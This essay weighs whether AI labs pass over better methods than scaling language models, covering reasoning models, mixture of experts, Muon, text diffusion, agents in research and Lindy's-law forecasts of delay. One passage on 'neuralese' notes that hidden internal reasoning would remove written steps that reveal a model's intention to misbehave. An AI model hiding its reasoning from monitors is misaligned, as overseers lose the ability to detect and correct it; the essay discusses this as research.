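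Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A month earlier, the chip maker Nvidia had agreed to give SSI access to its newest computing platform, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports. SSI expected its computing power to grow tenfold within a year. It had no revenue and had published no research, so outsiders could not judge whether its approach was better.

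Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, raised a different objection in a 2025 interview. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent system should learn from the results of its own actions throughout its life. Ordinary neural networks are bad at learning continually. In 2024 work, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image tasks in succession. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, because it had gradually lost the ability to learn. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented the decline. Sutton has also outlined a complete design for an intelligent system, called OaK, but it depends on reliable methods of continual learning that don't yet exist.

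Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like the brain, doubts that language models can ever become continual learners. Developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it. After that, the model can use new information in the text it is working on, but its weights don't change. A person who spends a year in a new field builds each idea on earlier ones. To imitate that year of learning, a model with fixed weights would have to simulate the whole process while reading one very long text. Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people can't teach it to do this.

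Readers debated Byrnes's argument in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One objected that labs no longer rely on imitation alone, since they also use reinforcement learning, and that "practicality and economics" may explain why released models don't keep learning. A lab that replaces its model every couple of months would gain little from one that kept learning after release. Each customer would also need a separate copy, and would have to start again with each new model. If this is right, labs have a sound commercial reason to postpone continual learning, although they may be unable to add it to their existing models later if Byrnes is right.

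None of these critics has publicly shown a system that could replace a leading language model. The labs are therefore in a similar position to engine makers in 1930, who had theoretical reasons to expect trouble with propellers but no working jet engine to adopt. A lab that rejects these ideas may be making a mistake, but it isn't rejecting a method it knows is better.

### Three changes the labs did adopt

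Labs have quickly changed how they build language models when a rival has shown that a change works. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely available "reasoning model". Earlier models usually began answering immediately. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long series of steps first, rewarding it when the steps led to a good answer. On a difficult American high school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous leading model.

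OpenAI did not publish its method, but Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released its own in February. These rivals took about five months at most to follow OpenAI, and some had probably been working on the idea already. They could also keep their existing models and add a new stage of training.

Laboratories took much longer to adopt mixture of experts. This design divides parts of a network into many sections, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (about 6%) for each token. This makes a very large model much cheaper to train and run.

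Researchers at Google showed in 2017 that the mixture-of-experts design worked for language. Meta still chose a conventional network for its largest model in July 2024, saying it wanted training to be as stable as possible. It switched to mixture-of-experts in April 2025, four months after DeepSeek-V3 was released. By the end of that year, most developers of large open-weight models, which anyone can download, were using the design.

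Eight years is a long lag for AI. The design had drawbacks, since all the experts take up memory even when idle, and spreading them over many chips means moving a lot of data between them. Meta's engineers may have been right to avoid these problems in 2024, or too comfortable with a design they knew. Their reluctance didn't last long after a competitor trained a strong model cheaply.

The Muon optimizer spread much faster than the mixture of experts. An optimizer is the rule that sets how much to change each weight in response to the network's errors. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the changes to all the weights in a layer together. If the planned change would move the layer 100 times as far in one direction as in another, Muon makes the two moves about equal, so the network also learns in the weaker direction.

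Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, introduced Muon in late 2024 during a public contest to train a small language model quickly. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed only about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same result. That July, about nine months after Jordan introduced Muon, Moonshot released Kimi K2, one of the world's largest models at a trillion parameters, which it had trained with a modified version of Muon.

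Companies that adopt new methods this fast are not generally content with the methods they have. But all three changes let them keep the transformer, their training data and most of their software, so their record is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an idea that required them to start again.

### Writing many tokens at once

Text diffusion is a better test because it changes how a model generates text. Like diffusion image generators, a text diffusion model starts with noise. It then refines many tokens at once, whereas an ordinary language model produces them one after another.

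Google demonstrated an experimental diffusion version of its Gemini model in May 2025 and released DiffusionGemma, which anyone can download, in June 2026. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced in *DiffusionGemma* that the model could write up to four times as fast as an ordinary model. Thakoor (2026) explains in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* that it works on blocks of 256 tokens and completes about 20 on each pass through the network. A block therefore takes about 13 passes, compared with 256 for an ordinary model.

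Google built DiffusionGemma from an existing model, using less than 10% as many tokens as that model's original training had required. DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time with only a small loss of quality. Switching therefore takes little effort, at least for a model of this size, so the effort involved can't easily explain why labs haven't converted their leading models.

The cost of running the model may explain more. Before each pass, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, which can take much longer than the arithmetic for a single token. If fetching takes 10 milliseconds, the arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds per token, and the chip can do both at once, an ordinary model with one user writes a token every 10 milliseconds. The diffusion model spends 25.6 milliseconds per pass on its 256 tokens and completes 20 of them, or one every 1.3 milliseconds, so it is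 almost eight times as fast.

With 100 users, however, the ordinary model can write a token for each of them in the same 10 milliseconds, or one every 0.1 milliseconds overall. The diffusion model was already using all of the chip's arithmetic capacity, so it still needs about 1.3 milliseconds per token, which makes it about 13 times as expensive to run. Real systems are more complicated, but a company with a busy data center has less to gain from diffusion than a person with a chip to themselves.

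The California company Inception sells diffusion models anyway. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* describes customers who use them for search, voice and coding products, where speed matters most. The company released the next version, Mercury 3, in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, reports that in the company's own tests the model wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks while running four to eight times as fast. Its launch price for output was also lower than theirs. Inception could be accepting low profits to attract customers, but the price makes it harder to argue that diffusion is too expensive.

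Luna and Haiku are their makers' small, cheap models, so Mercury 3's results don't show that diffusion would improve the best models. Inception says Mercury 3 is more than 40 times as large as its first model and about three times as capable on standard tests. If that trend continues, the largest labs will soon have a stronger reason to switch to diffusion. For now, text diffusion looks like a specialized product that works well for some customers. Google's interest in it also suggests that its limited use is probably not due to labs being content with their current methods.

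### Thinking without words

A reasoning model writes its intermediate steps as text, and this limits how much it can carry from one step to the next. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities can hold at most about 17 bits of information, while the network uses thousands of numbers to represent the same step internally. A model that fed those numbers straight back into itself could in principle keep much more of its work.

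*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, predicted that a leading lab would adopt this method, which they called "neuralese", in March 2027. That date is still a few months away, and the leading labs still appear to rely mainly on written reasoning.

In December 2024 researchers at Meta tested a small model that replaced some of its written reasoning steps with internal numbers. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 97% on one set of logic puzzles but fell from 42.9% to 34.1% on grade-school mathematics problems, though it used far fewer steps on those. A lab that mainly wanted better mathematics would have had little reason to switch.

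A model that passes internal numbers forward is also slower to train. An ordinary model can practice predicting all the tokens in a 100-token passage at the same time, because the whole text is already there. A model that passes numbers forward has to finish calculating each step before it can begin the next. *AI 2027* gave this as the likely reason that labs had not adopted the method, and guessed that researchers would find techniques that made it worthwhile by 2027.

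Labs may also hold back to keep models' reasoning readable. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published a joint paper arguing that a model's written steps can reveal an intention to misbehave. They asked developers to consider this before choosing designs that would hide the steps. A lab that followed their advice would be showing precautionary reluctance. But cost and mixed results are enough to explain the delay so far, so it's hard to know how much caution adds. If such models became cheap to train and clearly performed better, labs that still declined to use them would probably be acting out of caution.

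### Improvements that disappear in a fair test

Most published improvements to language models might not help, so AI labs aren't necessarily complacent for adopting so few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer with the same software and tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were often small or came from people using the same software as the testers, which suggests that some gains depended on how researchers had written their programs.

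The study found benefits from mixtures of experts and from a few simple changes that developers later used widely. So the labs adopted at least some of the methods that did well in the study, though some labs took several more years to adopt mixtures of experts.

Developers of alternatives to the AdamW optimizer had often reported that their methods trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford University compared ten optimizers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, carefully tuning the settings for each one, including AdamW.

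Much of the advantage reported for alternatives to AdamW disappeared in fairer comparisons. The best of them, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Earlier comparisons had often used poor settings for AdamW, such as an unsuitable learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. Some had also compared models partway through training, when their ranking could still change.

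These results are hard to reconcile with Moonshot's report that Muon halved the computation it needed, since both teams tested models of roughly similar size. The difference may come from how well each team had tuned AdamW. Even a method that is only 1.1 times as fast would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run. But if the advantage kept shrinking as models grew, it could disappear at the size of a frontier lab's largest models, and Wen and colleagues didn't test any that big.

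A lab that reads about a method said to be twice as fast therefore has good reason to doubt it. Its engineers would have to test the method at several sizes, and most such tests would be disappointing. Labs are sensible not to try every proposal, although they will sometimes miss a good one. The need for testing also weakens Alexander's expectation that the labs would need only a few months to find a replacement for scaling. They may have plenty of proposals, but few have passed a fair test at any size, and some that work on small models will fail on large ones.

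### Rivals, rich outsiders and AI agents

Competition for customers should mean that few frontier labs are content with their current methods, but it also makes experiments riskier. A lab that spends a fifth of its computing power on a method that is unlikely to work has less left for its next language model, and may fall behind. This is the risk Alexander has in mind. It can push every lab toward the same safe method even if their researchers are all dissatisfied with it.

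Outside companies have no existing model to protect. Besides AMI Labs and SSI, they include Odyssey ML, which builds models that simulate the physical world. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026) reports that Amazon and the investment arms of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD joined Odyssey's €267 million funding round. By comparison, Whittle's company started work on the jet engine with £2,000. Critics of language models now have enough money to build serious systems, so the labs' lack of interest alone can't stop every alternative.

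Reluctance to adopt better methods could still slow down possible successors to language models. LeCun and Sutskever both left large laboratories to pursue their ideas, and had to hire new teams and find new computing power. A billion dollars buys a lot of experiments but may not pay for a model as large as the laboratories' best. Some approaches might look unimpressive until somebody builds them at that scale, just as neural networks looked unimpressive for decades.

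AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may reduce labs' reluctance to try new methods by making experiments cheaper. For example, an idea with a 1% chance of saving a lab $2 million is worth $20,000 on average, so the lab shouldn't test it if the test takes $20,000 of a researcher's time and $5,000 of computing. If an agent can do the researcher's work for $2,000, the test costs $7,000 and becomes worthwhile. But if the computing costs $50,000, the test still isn't worthwhile, however cheap the labor is.

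OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but the company also had much more computing power than before. It expected computing power to become a bigger constraint as agents removed other obstacles.

In November OpenAI published a second report, *The jagged frontier*, with estimates of its agents' success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over, so the agents may have improved by less than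 these figures suggest.

In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. Answers to a hypothetical question are only a rough guide, but they suggest that agents now do much of the work of testing an idea. Agents could be especially useful for fair comparisons like Wen's, which require hundreds of similar training runs.

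According to the September report, people still set OpenAI's research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. The Rundown AI reports that researchers were still criticizing the agents' judgment in November. The researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

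If researchers only ask agents to improve language models, making experiments easier to run will mostly produce better language models. That might even strengthen Alexander's claim, because a lab whose method keeps improving has less reason to look for another. But agents also help the labs' smaller rivals. Constantin reports that Inception used large groups of Mercury 3 agents to improve Mercury 3 itself, so a company with few researchers can now test more ideas than a company its size once could.

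In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, their preferred model, after early evidence suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the next week, the computing power used for certain training experiments with models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Within days, researchers had moved enough work to OpenAI's other models to offset about 85% of the drop. The figures do not show a move to a different kind of AI.

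## How much delay reluctance adds to a forecast of AI

If AI laboratories pass over a better method, human-level AI may arrive later than it could have. How much later depends on when researchers will find a new method and when making language models bigger will stop yielding worthwhile gains, and nobody knows either date.

### The wait for a new method

In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the wait for a new method with "Lindy's Law", a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expected the next advance of that importance in about nine years. Modern deep learning is about sixteen years old, so he expected the next advance on that scale in about sixteen. He also gave a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and of one like deep learning within five.

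These figures follow from a simple formula. If the last advance came t years ago, the chance that the next comes within s years is:

s / (s + t)

With t = 9 and s = 3, the chance is 3/12, or 25%. With t = 16, the chance is 5/21, or 24%, after five years and reaches 25% after five years and four months. The chance is 50% whenever s equals t.

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows how such a formula can arise. Suppose advances come at a constant rate of k a year, but nobody knows k. For any given k, the chance of waiting more than t years is e^(−kt). If every rate between 0 and some maximum K is equally plausible, the average of these chances is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is very close to 1/(Kt) once Kt is large. If t years have already passed, the chance of waiting more than another s years is 1/(K(t + s)) divided by 1/(Kt), or t/(t + s). The chance that the advance comes within those s years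 is 1 minus that, or s/(s + t).

Each year without an advance is evidence that the rate of advances is low, so the forecaster expects a longer wait even though the research has become no harder and the true rate has not changed.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives the same formula in another way and extends it to several past events. If n events have happened, the first T years ago, the chance of at least one more within s years is 1 − (T/(T + s))^n. Deep learning and the transformer make two events in sixteen years, which gives a 29% chance of another within three years. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the 2022 training that turned language models into chatbots, and written reasoning in 2024. Counting all four raises the chance to 50%, but the next event might then be fairly small.

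The answer changes far more if human-level AI requires a new method as fundamental as the multi-layer network, which Alexander dates to 1967. The formula then gives a 25% chance within about twenty years and a 50% chance by 2085. His argument that a new method could come soon therefore depends on his view that human-level AI will probably still use deep learning. He thinks so because the brain is a neural network, and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns.

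A constant rate is also doubtful. A contributor to the online discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected that technology keeps improving, which should make success more likely over time. Alexander agrees that the wait will probably be shorter than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI can increasingly help them. Ord's mathematics can allow for a rising rate. If the rate rises in proportion to the time since the last advance, the chance of an advance like the transformer within three years increases from 25% to 44%, and the median wait falls from nine years to less than four.

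Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works poorly when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Even at a constant rate, the rule gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance like the transformer.

### When a laboratory would switch

Alexander expects labs to avoid the risk of a new approach for as long as scaling keeps working. If he is right, they will start to switch only once researchers have found the new method and scaling has stopped working, and the changeover will take additional time.

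Suppose researchers find a better method at the start of 2029, scaling stops producing worthwhile gains at the start of 2031, and switching takes six months. Reluctant labs would adopt the method in mid-2031. Labs that switched as soon as they could would have adopted it in mid-2029, so reluctance delays adoption by two years. But if researchers don't find the method until 2033, no lab can adopt it before then, and reluctance adds no delay.

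A new company with enough computing power and no old product to protect could shorten the delay by starting to use the method at the beginning of 2029. If it first needed a year to raise money and hire, it would start in 2030, only six months later than a willing lab would have. The established labs might soon follow, as they did with reasoning models.

Scaling might also produce human-level AI without any new method, say in 2030. Reluctance to adopt a new method would then delay human-level AI only if that method could have produced it before then.

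A two-year delay in adoption would not necessarily delay human-level AI by two years, because the labs would still be improving language models between 2029 and 2031. If the new method would have done no better than language models in those years, the labs would lose nothing by waiting, and their delay would not count as good-enough reluctance.

Reluctance could cause a much longer delay by slowing the discovery of the method itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of finding it if everyone looks, but only 5% if the big labs don't. The average wait then rises from ten years to twenty. Alexander avoids this problem by assuming that the labs will already have suitable proposals when scaling stops. Critics of language models have raised billions of dollars to look for alternatives, so the search doesn't depend on the big labs alone, but nobody knows how much slower it would be without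 them.

### A rough estimate

A forecaster can estimate the average delay in adoption by multiplying three numbers: the chance that human-level AI requires a new method, the chance that labs will then know about the method but pass it over, and the number of years they will lose by doing so. With a 40% chance, a 30% chance and two years, the result is:

0.4 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.24 years, or about three months

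The 40% is only a guess. The other two numbers are roughly what the waiting-time formula gives if scaling stops producing gains four years from now. With t = 9, the chance that researchers find a method within four years is 4/13, or 31%. If they do, they find it an average of 2.2 years before the gains stop.

Using 31% for the labs' reluctance assumes they would ignore every new method until scaling failed, but their record suggests they wouldn't. They adopted reasoning models and the Muon optimizer within a year, although mixture of experts took eight years to become standard. An estimate of three months may therefore be too high for a method that is easy to test and add to existing models, and too low for one that requires labs to start again.

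Changing the three numbers gives a wide range of results:

| Chance that human-level AI requires a new method | Chance that labs know of it but pass it over | Years lost | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 2 | 3 months |
| 20% | 30% | 2 | 6 weeks |
| 80% | 30% | 2 | 6 months |
| 40% | 10% | 2 | 1 month |
| 40% | 60% | 2 | 6 months |
| 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 3 weeks |
| 40% | 30% | 5 | 7 months |
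| 80% | 60% | 5 | 2 years 5 months |

The average delay can mislead, because the original numbers give an 88% chance of no delay and a 12% chance of losing two years. Labs are also most likely to ignore alternatives when scaling is going well, which is when scaling is most likely to reach human-level AI without them. A forecaster who raises either the chance that labs ignore alternatives or the chance that alternatives are needed should therefore often lower the other.

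A delay of three months is tiny compared with the uncertainty about when researchers will find a new method. The formula gives a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years and a 25% chance that it will take more than 27 years.

Forecasts that extend a past trend already include the effect of ordinary reluctance. MIRI's 2013 article describes a survey that asked participants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Of the 43 guesses, 28 were later than the correct year, 1997, and one was "never". People who extended the trend in chess programs got almost exactly the right answer. Any reluctance among chess programmers had already slowed that trend. Someone who extends a long trend in AI should therefore add a delay only if they expect labs to become more reluctant.

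### Delays from caution

A law or a widely shared norm can hold back every method at once, so a delay caused by fear doesn't depend on whether human-level AI requires a new method. For example, a 30% chance of a two-year pause adds an average of seven months to the forecast, more than twice the estimated delay from contentment.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases where people could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. The group has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

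Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. Scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but safety is hard to show without experiments. A few people had a lot of influence over this taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

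Limits on the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies therefore built fewer plants and had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts thinks regulators are too cautious partly because people blame them when something they approve goes wrong but give them little credit when it goes well.

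These cases weaken the 2013 commenter's argument that nobody could slow AI because its parts were too profitable. But AI Impacts has a serious doubt about its own evidence: the people who held back might not have earned much by going ahead. A power company can't charge for the health benefits of cleaner air, and a vaccine maker might not have sold more doses by finishing a month earlier. AI companies expect to keep more of the value they create, so they have a stronger reason to resist limits. A ban on AI would also be harder to enforce than a ban on nuclear plants, because a data center training a new model can look much like one updating a search engine.

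*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a longer list of technologies that caution has slowed, including a vaccine against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also points out that valuable technologies can stall even when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Contentment with existing treatments is unlikely to explain that delay, since around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses in 1930.

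AI Impacts keeps a separate list of cases where people may have neglected a technology against their own interests for reasons other than caution. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names the "AI winters", when interest in AI collapsed, as a possible example, but AI Impacts has not investigated them.

Forecasters have occasionally estimated the chance of deliberate slowing. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the chances of ten necessary steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. They gave a 30% chance that regulation would prevent AI from reaching this level in time, because governments would probably act once machines threatened jobs and national security. They gave a 10% chance that AI itself would cause a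 delay, for example if an advanced but expensive system warned people to slow down. The chance of avoiding both delays is therefore 63%.

Their overall estimate was 0.4%. Without either kind of deliberate slowing it would still have been only about 0.6%, so caution was not the main reason for their low forecast. They were much more pessimistic about cost, giving AI only a 16% chance of becoming cheap enough to run. Their 30% can't be used directly to calculate the average delay, because it is the chance of missing a deadline, not the length of the delay.

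Other forecasts leave out deliberate slowing. MIRI's article cites a survey that asked experts to assume "beneficial political and economic development" and no catastrophe that would halt progress. Their median date for AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics and programming was 2035. A forecast based on that date would have to add the chance of a government pause. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause advanced AI development but has not become law.

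### 2025 and 2065, seen from December 2026

In 2013 the commenter expected human-level AI around 2025, and Luke Muehlhauser's median was about 2065. As of December 2026, people disagree about whether it has arrived. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that the leading systems should count as artificial general intelligence. He sets the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the question is already debatable.

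Muehlhauser had used an example from mathematics to explain why AI was so hard to predict. He wrote that in the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert expected everyone in his audience to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Hilbert thought nobody there would see a proof that √2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it isn't a solution to any ordinary polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. That proof came within a few years. Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Muehlhauser wrote.

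Recent forecasts are much closer to the commenter's date than to Muehlhauser's. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence fell over five years from about fifty years to about five. The midpoint between the two 2013 forecasts is 2045, so the commenter will have been closer if either Kokotajlo's or Ord's median proves right.

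Muehlhauser warned that nobody in 2013 should be 70% sure that AI would arrive by 2043. Kokotajlo now gives about a 76% chance that it will arrive by January 2037, though he has thirteen more years of evidence. Ord is closer to Muehlhauser's position. He gives an 80% chance that AI of the kind he describes will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now, and splits the rest between earlier and later dates.

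The two 2013 forecasts were forty years apart, and an average delay of three months would account for less than 1% of that gap. Even the highest estimate in the table, almost two and a half years, would account for only about 6%.

The commenter expected a sudden jump to far greater intelligence during the 2020s, but it has not happened. Three years of the decade remain, though even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts by 2028.
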